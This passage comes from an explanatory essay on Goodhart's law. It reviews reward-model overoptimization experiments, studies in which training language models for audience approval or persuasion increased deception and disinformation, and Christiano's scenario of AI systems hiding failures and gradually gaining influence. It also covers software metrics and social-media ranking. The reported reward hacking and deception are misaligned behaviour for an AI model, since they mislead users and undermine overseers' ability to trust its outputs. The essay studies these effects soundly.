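A measure can also fail even when no one moves resources away from what it leaves out. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization breaks the link between a proxy and a goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players. In the simplest case the score equals the goal plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve. The share of an improvement in the score that is real is then

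Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two vary equally, half of the apparent improvement is real. This is disappointing but not harmful, because a higher score still means a better result on average.

Pushing a measure harder can do harm if very large errors in the measure are common enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, which is how often extreme errors occur. Suppose a few papers collect thousands of citations through citation rings, and hardly any are good enough to earn that many honestly. A prize for the most cited paper will then usually go to a paper from a ring. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak Goodhart's law" for cases where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and "strong Goodhart's law" for cases where it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case,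 in which extreme quality is more common than extreme error and pushing harder continues to help.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmosphere's boundary layer, so a rule learned from low towers will fail for very high ones.

Causal Goodhart happens when acting on a measure changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build windmills, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind. A teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without the students learning more.

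In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for purposes of their own, as the rat-tail sellers of Hanoi did.

### Experiments with reward models

Researchers have observed proxy failure under controlled conditions in language model training. Developers often train a model on human preferences, but asking people to judge every answer would cost too much. Instead, developers have people compare a limited number of answers, then use those comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then learns to score well with the reward model, which is a proxy for what people want.

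In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences and optimized answers against those. One method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the optimized answers had moved from the original model's using d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard statistical distance).

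As they optimized harder, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α reflects how much the proxy helps at first and β how quickly it stops helping. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β, beyond which the answers are worse than if nobody had optimized them. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the gold score followed a similar formula with log d in place of the second d.

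Bigger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger language model started better but peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favor length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial effects because their models were too weak to produce them, and they warned that the formulas might not hold for more capable models.

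The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained the reward model on fresh comparisons over four rounds. The problem shrank with each round but didn't disappear, and most methods gained little after the third.

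More data also helps only modestly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

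Pushing a measure harder doesn't always reduce true quality. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, but the gold score leveled off instead of collapsing. They attribute this to a penalty that kept the models close to where they started. With a looser penalty, the gold score began to fall.

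The effect of training depended on which answers the reward model scored highly. Wang and colleagues used two reward models, and neither one's scores separated true statements from false ones. One gave higher scores to confident details and the other to a show of diligence. Language models trained against the one that favored diligence mostly stopped answering factual questions and explained how to look up the answer instead. They left 67% and 98% of such questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. Models trained against the one that favored confident details invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, though they had already done so in 83% and 95% before this training. Neither reward model penalized or rewarded going along with a user's wrong answer, and the models' tendency to do so hardly changed.

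The gold score was also a proxy. It ended higher than it started in all four combinations of language model and reward model, but the share of correct answers on a separate set of factual questions fell in all four, from 35% to 2% in the worst case.

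## Does a more capable competitor make a flawed measure more harmful?

A freelancer in Kenya could try only a few headlines for each article. An AI system can write hundreds at little cost, so a news site can search much more widely for one that draws clicks. The site can show them all to live readers and keep the one that gets clicked most.

Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments give a rough idea of how much wider search matters. When they picked the best of n answers, the distance from the original model was

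d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 3 answers d is 0.66, and with 300 it is 2.17. Another hundredfold increase, to 30,000, brings it only to 3.05. Optimization pressure rises quickly at first and then slowly, so cheap output should matter most in fields that used to try very few things. A newsroom that wrote three headlines per story might pass the point where pushing harder stops helping readers, while a company that already tested thousands of advertisements might notice little change. The formula assumes independent tries, though. A system that learns from each result and builds on what worked can go further with the same number.

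AI systems can also fake an audience by generating clicks and comments, as software does with fake listeners on music streaming services. This raises the measure without benefiting any reader.

AI may also lack the concern for the goal that kept competitors in Braganza's model from chasing the score alone. Software doesn't get bored with pointless work, so a field where AI does most of the work may drift closer to the proxy. This is only an inference from Braganza's model, and there are reasons to doubt it. Developers train language models to be honest and to refuse some requests, which might restrain them as conscience restrains competitors in Braganza's model. But further training can change how honest a language model is, perhaps without anybody intending it. People also still decide what to publish, though an editor who leaves the dull writing to a machine may have less reason to object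 to it.

### Why trial and error favors some goals

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that AI will help people much more with some goals than with others. He imagines a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can also build a model of how Bob reacts and search for a message that will persuade him. Both methods work because the campaign soon finds out whether it has succeeded.

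Suppose somebody wants to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Nobody will know for years whether the help was any good, so the helper can't learn by trial and error and has to understand the question. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well. Goals that are easy to measure over a short period already have an advantage, and machine learning widens it by making it possible to try far more strategies than people could.

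This does harm only once the proxy and the goal diverge. A police force can reduce complaints by policing better, and at first that may be the easiest way. A system that keeps searching will eventually find other ways, such as hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining. Christiano expects that, for a while, people will notice these tactics and fix the measures. But as the systems become more complicated, people will need AI to find the fixes, and they will have to train that AI on something measurable too.

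There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and the systems would be pursuing easily measured goals, including the appearance of prosperity. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

In the discussion of Christiano's post, Tobias Baumann asked why AI would make the problem worse, since human organizations also chase what is easy to measure and a truly general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that the problem wasn't a necessary feature of AI, but the argument was about machine learning as it existed then, much of which amounts to "try a bunch of things and do more of what works".

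This concession makes the argument more plausible but also more dependent on how developers train their systems. Language models have since become useful for many tasks that have no quick score, so Bob could ask one to set out the case against Alice. They can do such tasks largely because they first learn from things people wrote. Developers then usually train them further on some kind of score, and Christiano's worry applies to that stage.

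The argument also does not settle whether Bob ends up worse off. AI can get better at both kinds of goals even as the gap between them widens, so Bob could get better advice than before and also face more skillful manipulation.

### Are smarter agents worse agents?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson treats the scenario as an agency problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do something but can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent may then collect an agency rent, a gain beyond ordinary pay, and the principal may get less of what they wanted.

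Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow in proportion to the activity. If AI agents did twice as much for people, those people would lose about twice as much compared with a perfect arrangement, but they would also gain about twice as much. Christiano's scenario requires the losses to outgrow the gains until people are worse off than before. Hanson knows of nothing in the large economic literature on agency that supports this.

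Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, when luck affects the results, when they are difficult to replace and when they can coordinate with one another. They haven't found that more intelligent agents are harder to manage, all else equal. Their models typically assume that agents reason perfectly, and the losses still tend to be modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and it is far from obvious that the child would do better with less capable ones.

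This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone makes a servant dangerous. History also gives it some support. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have relied on more and more proxies and optimized them harder, and living standards have risen enormously. But as in the two-feature example with the growing budget, people can be better off than before even as the loss from using a measure grows.

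But the models in this literature also assume a very capable principal. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, for example, the employer knows what the unmeasured work is worth and sets the bonus accordingly. When a perfectly rational employer writes the contract, a perfectly rational employee does little damage. The worry about AI is that agents will think of things their principals didn't, and economists have rarely modeled this. An extensive search, with help from several contract theorists, turned up only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which is unlikely to be true of the twelve-year-old monarch.

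A small change in how effort translates into results can also completely change which contract is best in these models, so modest losses in one model are weak evidence about a different situation. Most of the models also rest on the assumption that courts will enforce the contract. These limitations don't support Christiano's scenario either, but they mean that the literature can't settle the question and that Hanson's argument depends more on his appeal to the burden of proof.

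Some of the factors Hanson lists could go either way with AI. AI systems are easy to copy, which makes any one agent easier to replace and should push rents down. But copies of the same model working for different companies might coordinate more easily than human employees.

Christiano has since explained that the scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents and gradually build up influence, leaving people with a smaller share of control over the future even if they were richer. This loss of control could happen even if every measure worked as well as it does now.

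Hanson's argument seems strongest where somebody who knows the goal hires the agent and can dismiss it, as a newspaper owner can dismiss an editor. It is weaker for a whole field that depends on clicks, because no one hired the field or can dismiss it.

### Would people use AI to repair the measures?

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, raised a different objection in a comment on Christiano's post. He argued that a world that gets by with bad proxies wouldn't last. If people have AI that does roughly what they want, he wrote, they will immediately use it to build AI that does so more reliably, and will "collectively largely reverse things like Facebook click-maximization manipulation". If they have already lost the power to reverse such things, he expected them to go on to lose nearly all control of the future.

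Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied that roughly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people asked them to solve alignment. The plan to use them this way is most plausible if people can check the solutions, but then supervising AI would have been fairly easy anyway.

Shulman is probably right that good AI would make it easier to design a better news feed. But a company that earns money from clicks has little reason to adopt one, and if it did so alone it could lose users to its rivals, much as Princeton lost standing when it fought grade inflation by itself. The objection depends heavily on people acting "collectively". It is stronger where people can act on their own. For example, a reader could have an AI assistant choose articles from across the web and ignore the platform's ranking.

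### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests whether training language models to win over an audience also makes them less honest. The title refers to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch to represent competitions that push everyone to sacrifice things they value.

Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. The instructions for all three tasks told the model to stay true to the source.

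For every product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated readers then read both and chose one. A third model, gpt-4o-mini, played all the readers, using characters from a collection of biographies that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model on the version the majority preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In the second, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated readers had thought of each version.

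Each trained model then competed against its untrained original on 1,024 new items per job. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the output for problems. In the table, a 50% win rate would mean an even match.

| Job and problem | Model | Training | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | Rejection | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
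| | Llama | Rejection | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | Rejection | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | Rejection | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | Rejection | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
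| | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | Rejection | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou report that sales rose 6.3% with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, vote share rose 4.9% with 22.3% more disinformation, and engagement rose 7.5% with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even match. The 6.3% gain in sales therefore means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests, not that anyone bought more.

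Two of the pairs also combine figures from different runs, and only the social media pair comes from a single run. The 6.3-point sales gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from Llama with text feedback. In the election pair, the gain in votes came from Llama and the rise in disinformation came from Qwen.

Some of the percentages are also large because the starting numbers were small. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The social media increase is more substantial, from about 17 flagged posts to about 49.

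"Disinformation" here means that the text contained a number that wasn't in the source. One post said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. By this definition, a true figure from another source counts as disinformation, but a false claim without a number doesn't. For misrepresentation, GPT-4o looked for unfair or deceptive business practices, such as a pitch that called a watch case silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

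The pattern varied across models and simulated audiences. Qwen misrepresented products more often but barely improved at selling. Llama became more popular on social media while inventing fewer numbers. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers who had an age, sex, education and income but no biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average and populist language in campaign statements by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and the rise in social media disinformation shrank from 71% to 9%.

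It is also unclear how much of the damage came from competition. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with models that had received the same amount of training on randomly chosen versions. Fine-tuning can make a model less truthful even when nobody is selecting for popularity. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that truthfulness fell about as much in models trained on ordinary Reddit posts as in models trained on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The effect may have been smaller in El and Zou's models because they learned from their own writing, but only a control group could show this.

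### What simulated audiences can't show

The simulated readers had no way to check a claim. A real customer who orders a silicone case and receives a leather one can return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller in future. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and might punish invented facts, which could reduce the harm. The simulated readers also had to pick one of the two versions, whereas a real person can reject both.

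The researchers also tested a trained Llama model on real people, showing 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products and asking which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it had won from simulated customers. So training on a simulated audience can produce text that real people find more appealing, at least in this case. But the participants spent no money and never received a product. They also didn't judge campaign statements or social media posts, where the simulated results for disinformation were larger.

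The simulation would be more realistic in a market where AI assistants shop on people's behalf. A seller's model would then write for a buyer's model instead of directly for people, and the measure would depend on which features of the text make the buyer's model more likely to choose the product.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model to maximize its own gains from bargaining made it a better negotiator but less honest. The training didn't reward deception, and it penalized large departures from the original model. El and Zou reported a similar result in a different setup, where the reward was an audience's approval rather than the agent's own payoff.

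Two other results are less clear. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that 50 steps of reinforcement learning toward a business goal raised the rate of deception by only 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Such a short training run can't rule out a larger effect later. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents competing in bids deceived by default. Telling them that deception was allowed made them deceive more but didn't help them win. In bids that ran over several turns, one group of models won 80% of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when they permitted it. If too much lying loses business, competition should discourage the excess but may still reward the amount that works.

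### Persuading real people

Better evidence about human audiences comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Most participants discussed a political issue with a model that tried to change their mind, and they rated their agreement before and after. The researchers then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

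One of their methods closely resembles the reward-model experiments. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. The chatbot then generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasiveness of a small Llama model from about 6 percentage points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

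Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add about 1.6 points of persuasion, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A developer with a modest model and a good record of what worked can therefore optimize strongly for a measure.

Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence changed participants' opinions more than telling it to appeal to their moral values or tell stories. Opinions moved by 10.6 points with the facts and evidence instruction, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to focus on facts and evidence, but fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

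Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. This may be because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones, rather than because it tends to choose falsehoods. The cause makes little difference to the person being persuaded, and in one experiment at least a third of the change in opinion remained a month later.

The participants were real people, and they didn't punish inaccuracy enough to make honesty the better strategy. But they were paid to take part, the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and nobody argued the other side. In an election, voters also hear from opponents and journalists, who might expose some of the false claims. But the opponents might also be using a model with the same incentives.

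### Doubling the output of a software company

Outside the laboratory, software companies have been using AI to raise a measure of productivity. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before merging.

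*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company and more than 196,000 pull requests. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month before the target and 44.3 by April 2026. A developer's own use of AI accounted for about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the increase happened at roughly the same time for everyone, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of it was due to AI.

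A public target like this gives people a reason to cheat by splitting their work into smaller pieces, so He and colleagues looked for signs of it. Output rose when each developer started using AI and kept growing with use, rather than jumping when the target was announced to everyone. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting would have made it smaller. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise.

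This looks like real work, and it counts against the idea that a measure becomes unreliable as soon as AI starts to optimize for it. The additional output did cost money, since the company's spending on one of its AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

The main loss was in human review, which the target left out. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which resources move away from whatever the proxy omits, although human review remained far above its lower bound.

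It is hard to tell whether less human review did any harm. If AI reviewers catch the same mistakes, the company has saved its engineers a lot of time. A stable rate of reversals is encouraging, but somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can reverse the change, and people were looking at less of the code. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality but couldn't rule out slower damage, such as code that will be hard to maintain. They also describe the company as an unusually favorable place for AI, with no limits on what developers could spend on it.

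### More code, but how much more software?

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

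The closer a measure was to finished software, the less it rose. With all three kinds of tools, the estimates were as follows:

| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who paid programmers by the line would think that AI had made them 17 times as productive. The figures also make pull request size a weaker check at the company that doubled its pull requests. Larger pull requests show that developers weren't splitting their work, but they may not accomplish more, because AI tools add so many lines.

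Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to build and prepare a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight:

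output = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

This kind of bottleneck reduces what people gain from AI, but it can also protect them. While a person has to approve each release, a large volume of poor code can't all reach users. The protection lasts only as long as companies require that person's approval, and the company that doubled its pull requests had begun to approve some automatically.

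Even the number of releases is a proxy, because a released program might have no users. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in two marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

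The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover the good ones. Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell which, and their data leave out software that companies build for their own use. So far the numbers fit the weak version of Goodhart's law better than the strong one, because developers made more apps and people used new apps about as much as before.

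## How does the market for attention decide what gets made?

People have only so many hours to use apps, however many new ones developers release. The economist Herbert Simon made the general point in a 1971 essay on how to design organizations. He argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015), and people then need to allocate their attention efficiently among too many sources (quoted in Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations*).

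Somebody who follows 500 accounts on social media can't read everything they post, so software picks what appears in the feed. Most of the large platforms are free to use and funded by advertisers, who are buying users' attention. A platform therefore earns more the longer users stay and the more ads they see. It can earn as much from ten minutes a user spends arguing with a stranger as from ten minutes spent learning to fix a bicycle.

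### Paying creators by the view

Some of this money goes to the people who make the posts, videos and songs. YouTube, for example, gives many creators a share of the ad revenue from their videos. Suppose a creator earns $4 per thousand views and has 40 hours to spare. A carefully researched documentary would take all 40 hours and draw 50,000 views, worth $200. Ten quick videos reacting to the news would take four hours each and draw 20,000 views apiece, worth $800 in total. Viewers might value the documentary far more, but the creator earns the same amount per view however much the viewer valued the video.

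Music streaming services typically put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it by streams. Actual contracts are more complicated, but the basic formula is

payment = pool × own streams ÷ all streams

Suppose a service has two subscribers who each put $7 into a pool, which is divided according to plays. In one month, the first plays a folk singer 20 times and the second plays recordings of rain 180 times, mostly while asleep. The folk singer gets $14 × 20 ÷ 200, or $1.40, and whoever recorded the rain gets $12.60. Most of the first subscriber's money goes to recordings they never played.

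Now suppose someone uploads recordings of ocean waves, and the second subscriber adds 200 plays of those. The pool is still $14, so the folk singer's payment falls to 70 cents even though the singer's one fan is listening as much as before. Fake streams take money from real musicians in the same way. Advertising reduces the problem a little because extra views can bring in extra revenue, but the hours people have still limit views.

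### How platforms rank posts

A creator who depends on views also depends on the ranking. Before showing someone a post, a platform's software estimates the probability that this person will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first action and w₁ is its weight. Posts with higher scores generally appear higher in the feed.

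Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 27, and a reply that the post's author responded to 75, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a social media research center at New York University. The formula also took account of signs of dislike, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet", and these had a high weight too, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

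In this example, two posts compete for the top of someone's feed. One is a politician's insult and the other explains how to claim a tax refund. The percentages below are invented, but the first column of scores uses Twitter's 2023 weights for likes, retweets and replies.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 27 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
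|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| Tax guide | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The person is ten times as likely to like or retweet the guide as the insult, but the insult easily ranks higher because it is more likely to provoke a reply. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 5, the guide ranks higher. The order changes at a weight of 6. The reader behaves the same way in both cases, so the ranking depends on how many likes the company decides an angry reply is worth, as well as on what people engage with.

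Companies fairly often change how much each user action counts in ranking posts. X published its weights again in August 2026, in a release Slashdot covered. According to figures in Social Media Today, copying a post's link now counts about 40 times as much as a like, and a reply about 10 times as much. In 2023, a reply counted 54 times as much as a like.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the software's reply predictions were the main reason people saw ragebait, posts designed to make them angry. X then multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, which pushed strangers' posts down by comparison. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He ran the product, so his figure should probably be treated with some caution.

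### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook had already tried to reward conversation. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family, and it gave comments and reshares much more weight than likes. Mark Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The goal was reasonable, but people also comment on things that make them furious.

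In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on leaked internal documents in which Facebook's own researchers had warned that the new ranking favored angry and divisive posts. Political parties in Europe had told the company that they were posting more attacks because attacks now did better. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. This is unusually direct testimony that a ranking formula changed what people made as well as what they saw, although politicians may have been glad to blame an algorithm.

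The Washington Post reported the same year that Facebook had once counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. When the company cut the reaction's weight to zero in 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before.

### What users say about their feeds

If engagement is a good guide to what people want, people should prefer the posts that an engagement ranking selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). They recruited 806 American users, some of whom took part more than once. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants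 then rated all the tweets in random order. The study didn't assign anyone to a new feed, so it can't show the effects of reading either selection for months.

The tweets chosen for engagement were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

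For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they liked the engagement ranking's choices very slightly better than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the most recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it succeeded by that measure while choosing political tweets that people said they wanted less.

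A later study of X suggests that replies are part of the explanation. Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users about their personal values in the fall of 2024 and compared the answers with what appeared in their feeds. According to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the accounts people chose to follow tended to match their values, but X was more likely to amplify posts that went against those values. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, and used replies to confront things they didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, 404 Media reports, but seemed to have an outsized effect on what X showed people next. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other explanations.

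In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds according to the values they wanted to see. The order of posts in these feeds did not correlate with the order in their engagement feeds.

### Experiments that changed the feed

Researchers have since changed people's feeds for weeks or months at a time. William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for Bluesky, a smaller rival of X that lets outsiders supply the ranking algorithm, and randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to them around the 2024 presidential election. Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement-ranked feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). The third feed showed toxic posts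 and people who post constantly less prominently. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, but reported no change in well-being. The algorithmic feed showed posts from political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and entertainment 21% more often. It showed posts from news organizations 58% less often, which makes reporting a poor investment for anyone deciding whether to pay for it.

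Switching the algorithm on also moved people's views on current issues in a conservative direction, but switching it off didn't move them back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people had started following activists the algorithm showed them, and kept following them afterward. This complicates any comparison with a chronological feed, including the one in the 2023 audit, because an algorithm may have influenced which accounts people follow.

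A platform that sells ads could lose revenue by showing people less toxic content. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a field experiment in which researchers reduced the toxic content people saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. People spent about 9% less time on Facebook per day, and saw and clicked on fewer ads.

Other results are more encouraging. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts far down people's feeds on X for a week. These users felt about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and the researchers found no significant change in visits, likes, reposts or time spent. The hostile posts hadn't been drawing more engagement than milder political posts, which may be why X lost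 so little. The experiment was also short, and a larger one might have detected a small loss.

The largest test so far ran for six months around the 2024 election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. The alternatives included ranking posts higher if they showed curiosity or compassion, and adding news from reliable outlets. On average, the alternative feeds reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. That effect is tiny, but the test covered only the time people spent on desktop computers.

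Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. A few academics were able to increase time on X with a browser extension, so X can't have been getting as much of people's time as possible. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do better for society without losing business. But people in the experiment reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly those who got extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

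None of these experiments changed what creators earn. A browser extension can hide an insult from one reader, but the politician who wrote it still gets everyone else's attention and has no reason to write something better. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, creators would probably adapt, as the Polish party did in the other direction. The effect could therefore be much larger than in the experiments, but nobody has measured it.

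### When is a click good evidence of what people want?

Platforms can reply that people's behavior shows what they want more accurately than their answers to surveys. Plenty of people say they want serious news and then watch videos of dogs. Nobody forces them to, and it seems patronizing to tell them that they didn't really want to watch the videos.

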